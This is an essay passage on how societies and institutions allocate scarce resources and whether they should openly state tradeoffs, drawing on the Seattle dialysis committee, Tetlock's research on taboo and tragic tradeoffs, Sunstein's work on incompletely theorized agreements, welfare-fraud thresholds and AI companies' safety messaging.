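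In the early 1960s, a Seattle hospital had too few kidney dialysis machines, and a committee of local residents chose patients partly by judging their worth to the community. The public was appalled when it learned of this. In 1972 Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for almost everyone who needed it, so nobody had to choose among kidney patients. But people with other fatal diseases had no such guarantee, and money spent on dialysis couldn't also pay for their treatment. Calabresi and Bobbitt think societies often move from one method of allocating scarce resources to another as people discover what each method sacrifices.

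Experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues help explain the reluctance to be open. Their paper *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000) distinguishes a *taboo tradeoff*, which sets a sacred value such as life against money, from a *tragic tradeoff* between two sacred values. Participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars either on a transplant to save a boy's life or on the hospital's other needs. They judged him more harshly if he thought about it for a long time, even if he finally saved the boy. When he had to choose which of two boys to save, they thought better of him for taking his time.

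A company has the same incentive to avoid looking calculating. If it announces that it will accept a few more dangerous answers in return for more sales, customers may be outraged, even if its model is safer than its rivals'. It can avoid the outrage by saying its model is both safe and helpful.

### Should some choices remain unstated?

There are arguments for leaving such choices vague. If a government publishes a price for a life, people may start to treat lives as things with prices. Vagueness can also help people cooperate, because they can often agree on a decision even if they would never agree on the reasons for it, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Openness can also lead to a worse decision. The hospital's million dollars might save five other patients, but an administrator who expects public anger may feel forced to spend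 it on the one boy in the newspapers. And if Amsterdam had published exactly which answers led to a fraud investigation, dishonest applicants could have changed theirs.

But an institution that keeps quiet about a choice still makes it. A vague policy on welfare fraud becomes an exact threshold in the software, often set by an engineer whom nobody asked to weigh the values involved. People can't object to a setting they don't know exists, and researchers can't find out whether another would be better. The people harmed by a setting also often have the least influence over the institution, so relying on its good intentions is risky.

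Some benefits of vagueness don't require keeping the setting secret. By Sunstein's reasoning, a city council can agree on a threshold even if its members have different reasons for it. To prevent cheating, the city could show the details to an independent auditor and publish only the error rates for each group. The danger that public anger will force a bad decision is harder to address. Tetlock's findings suggest that an official will do better by explaining who else needs the money, since people respond very differently to choosing between two patients than to choosing between a patient and a budget. This explanation is also more honest, as long as the money really would go to the other patients.
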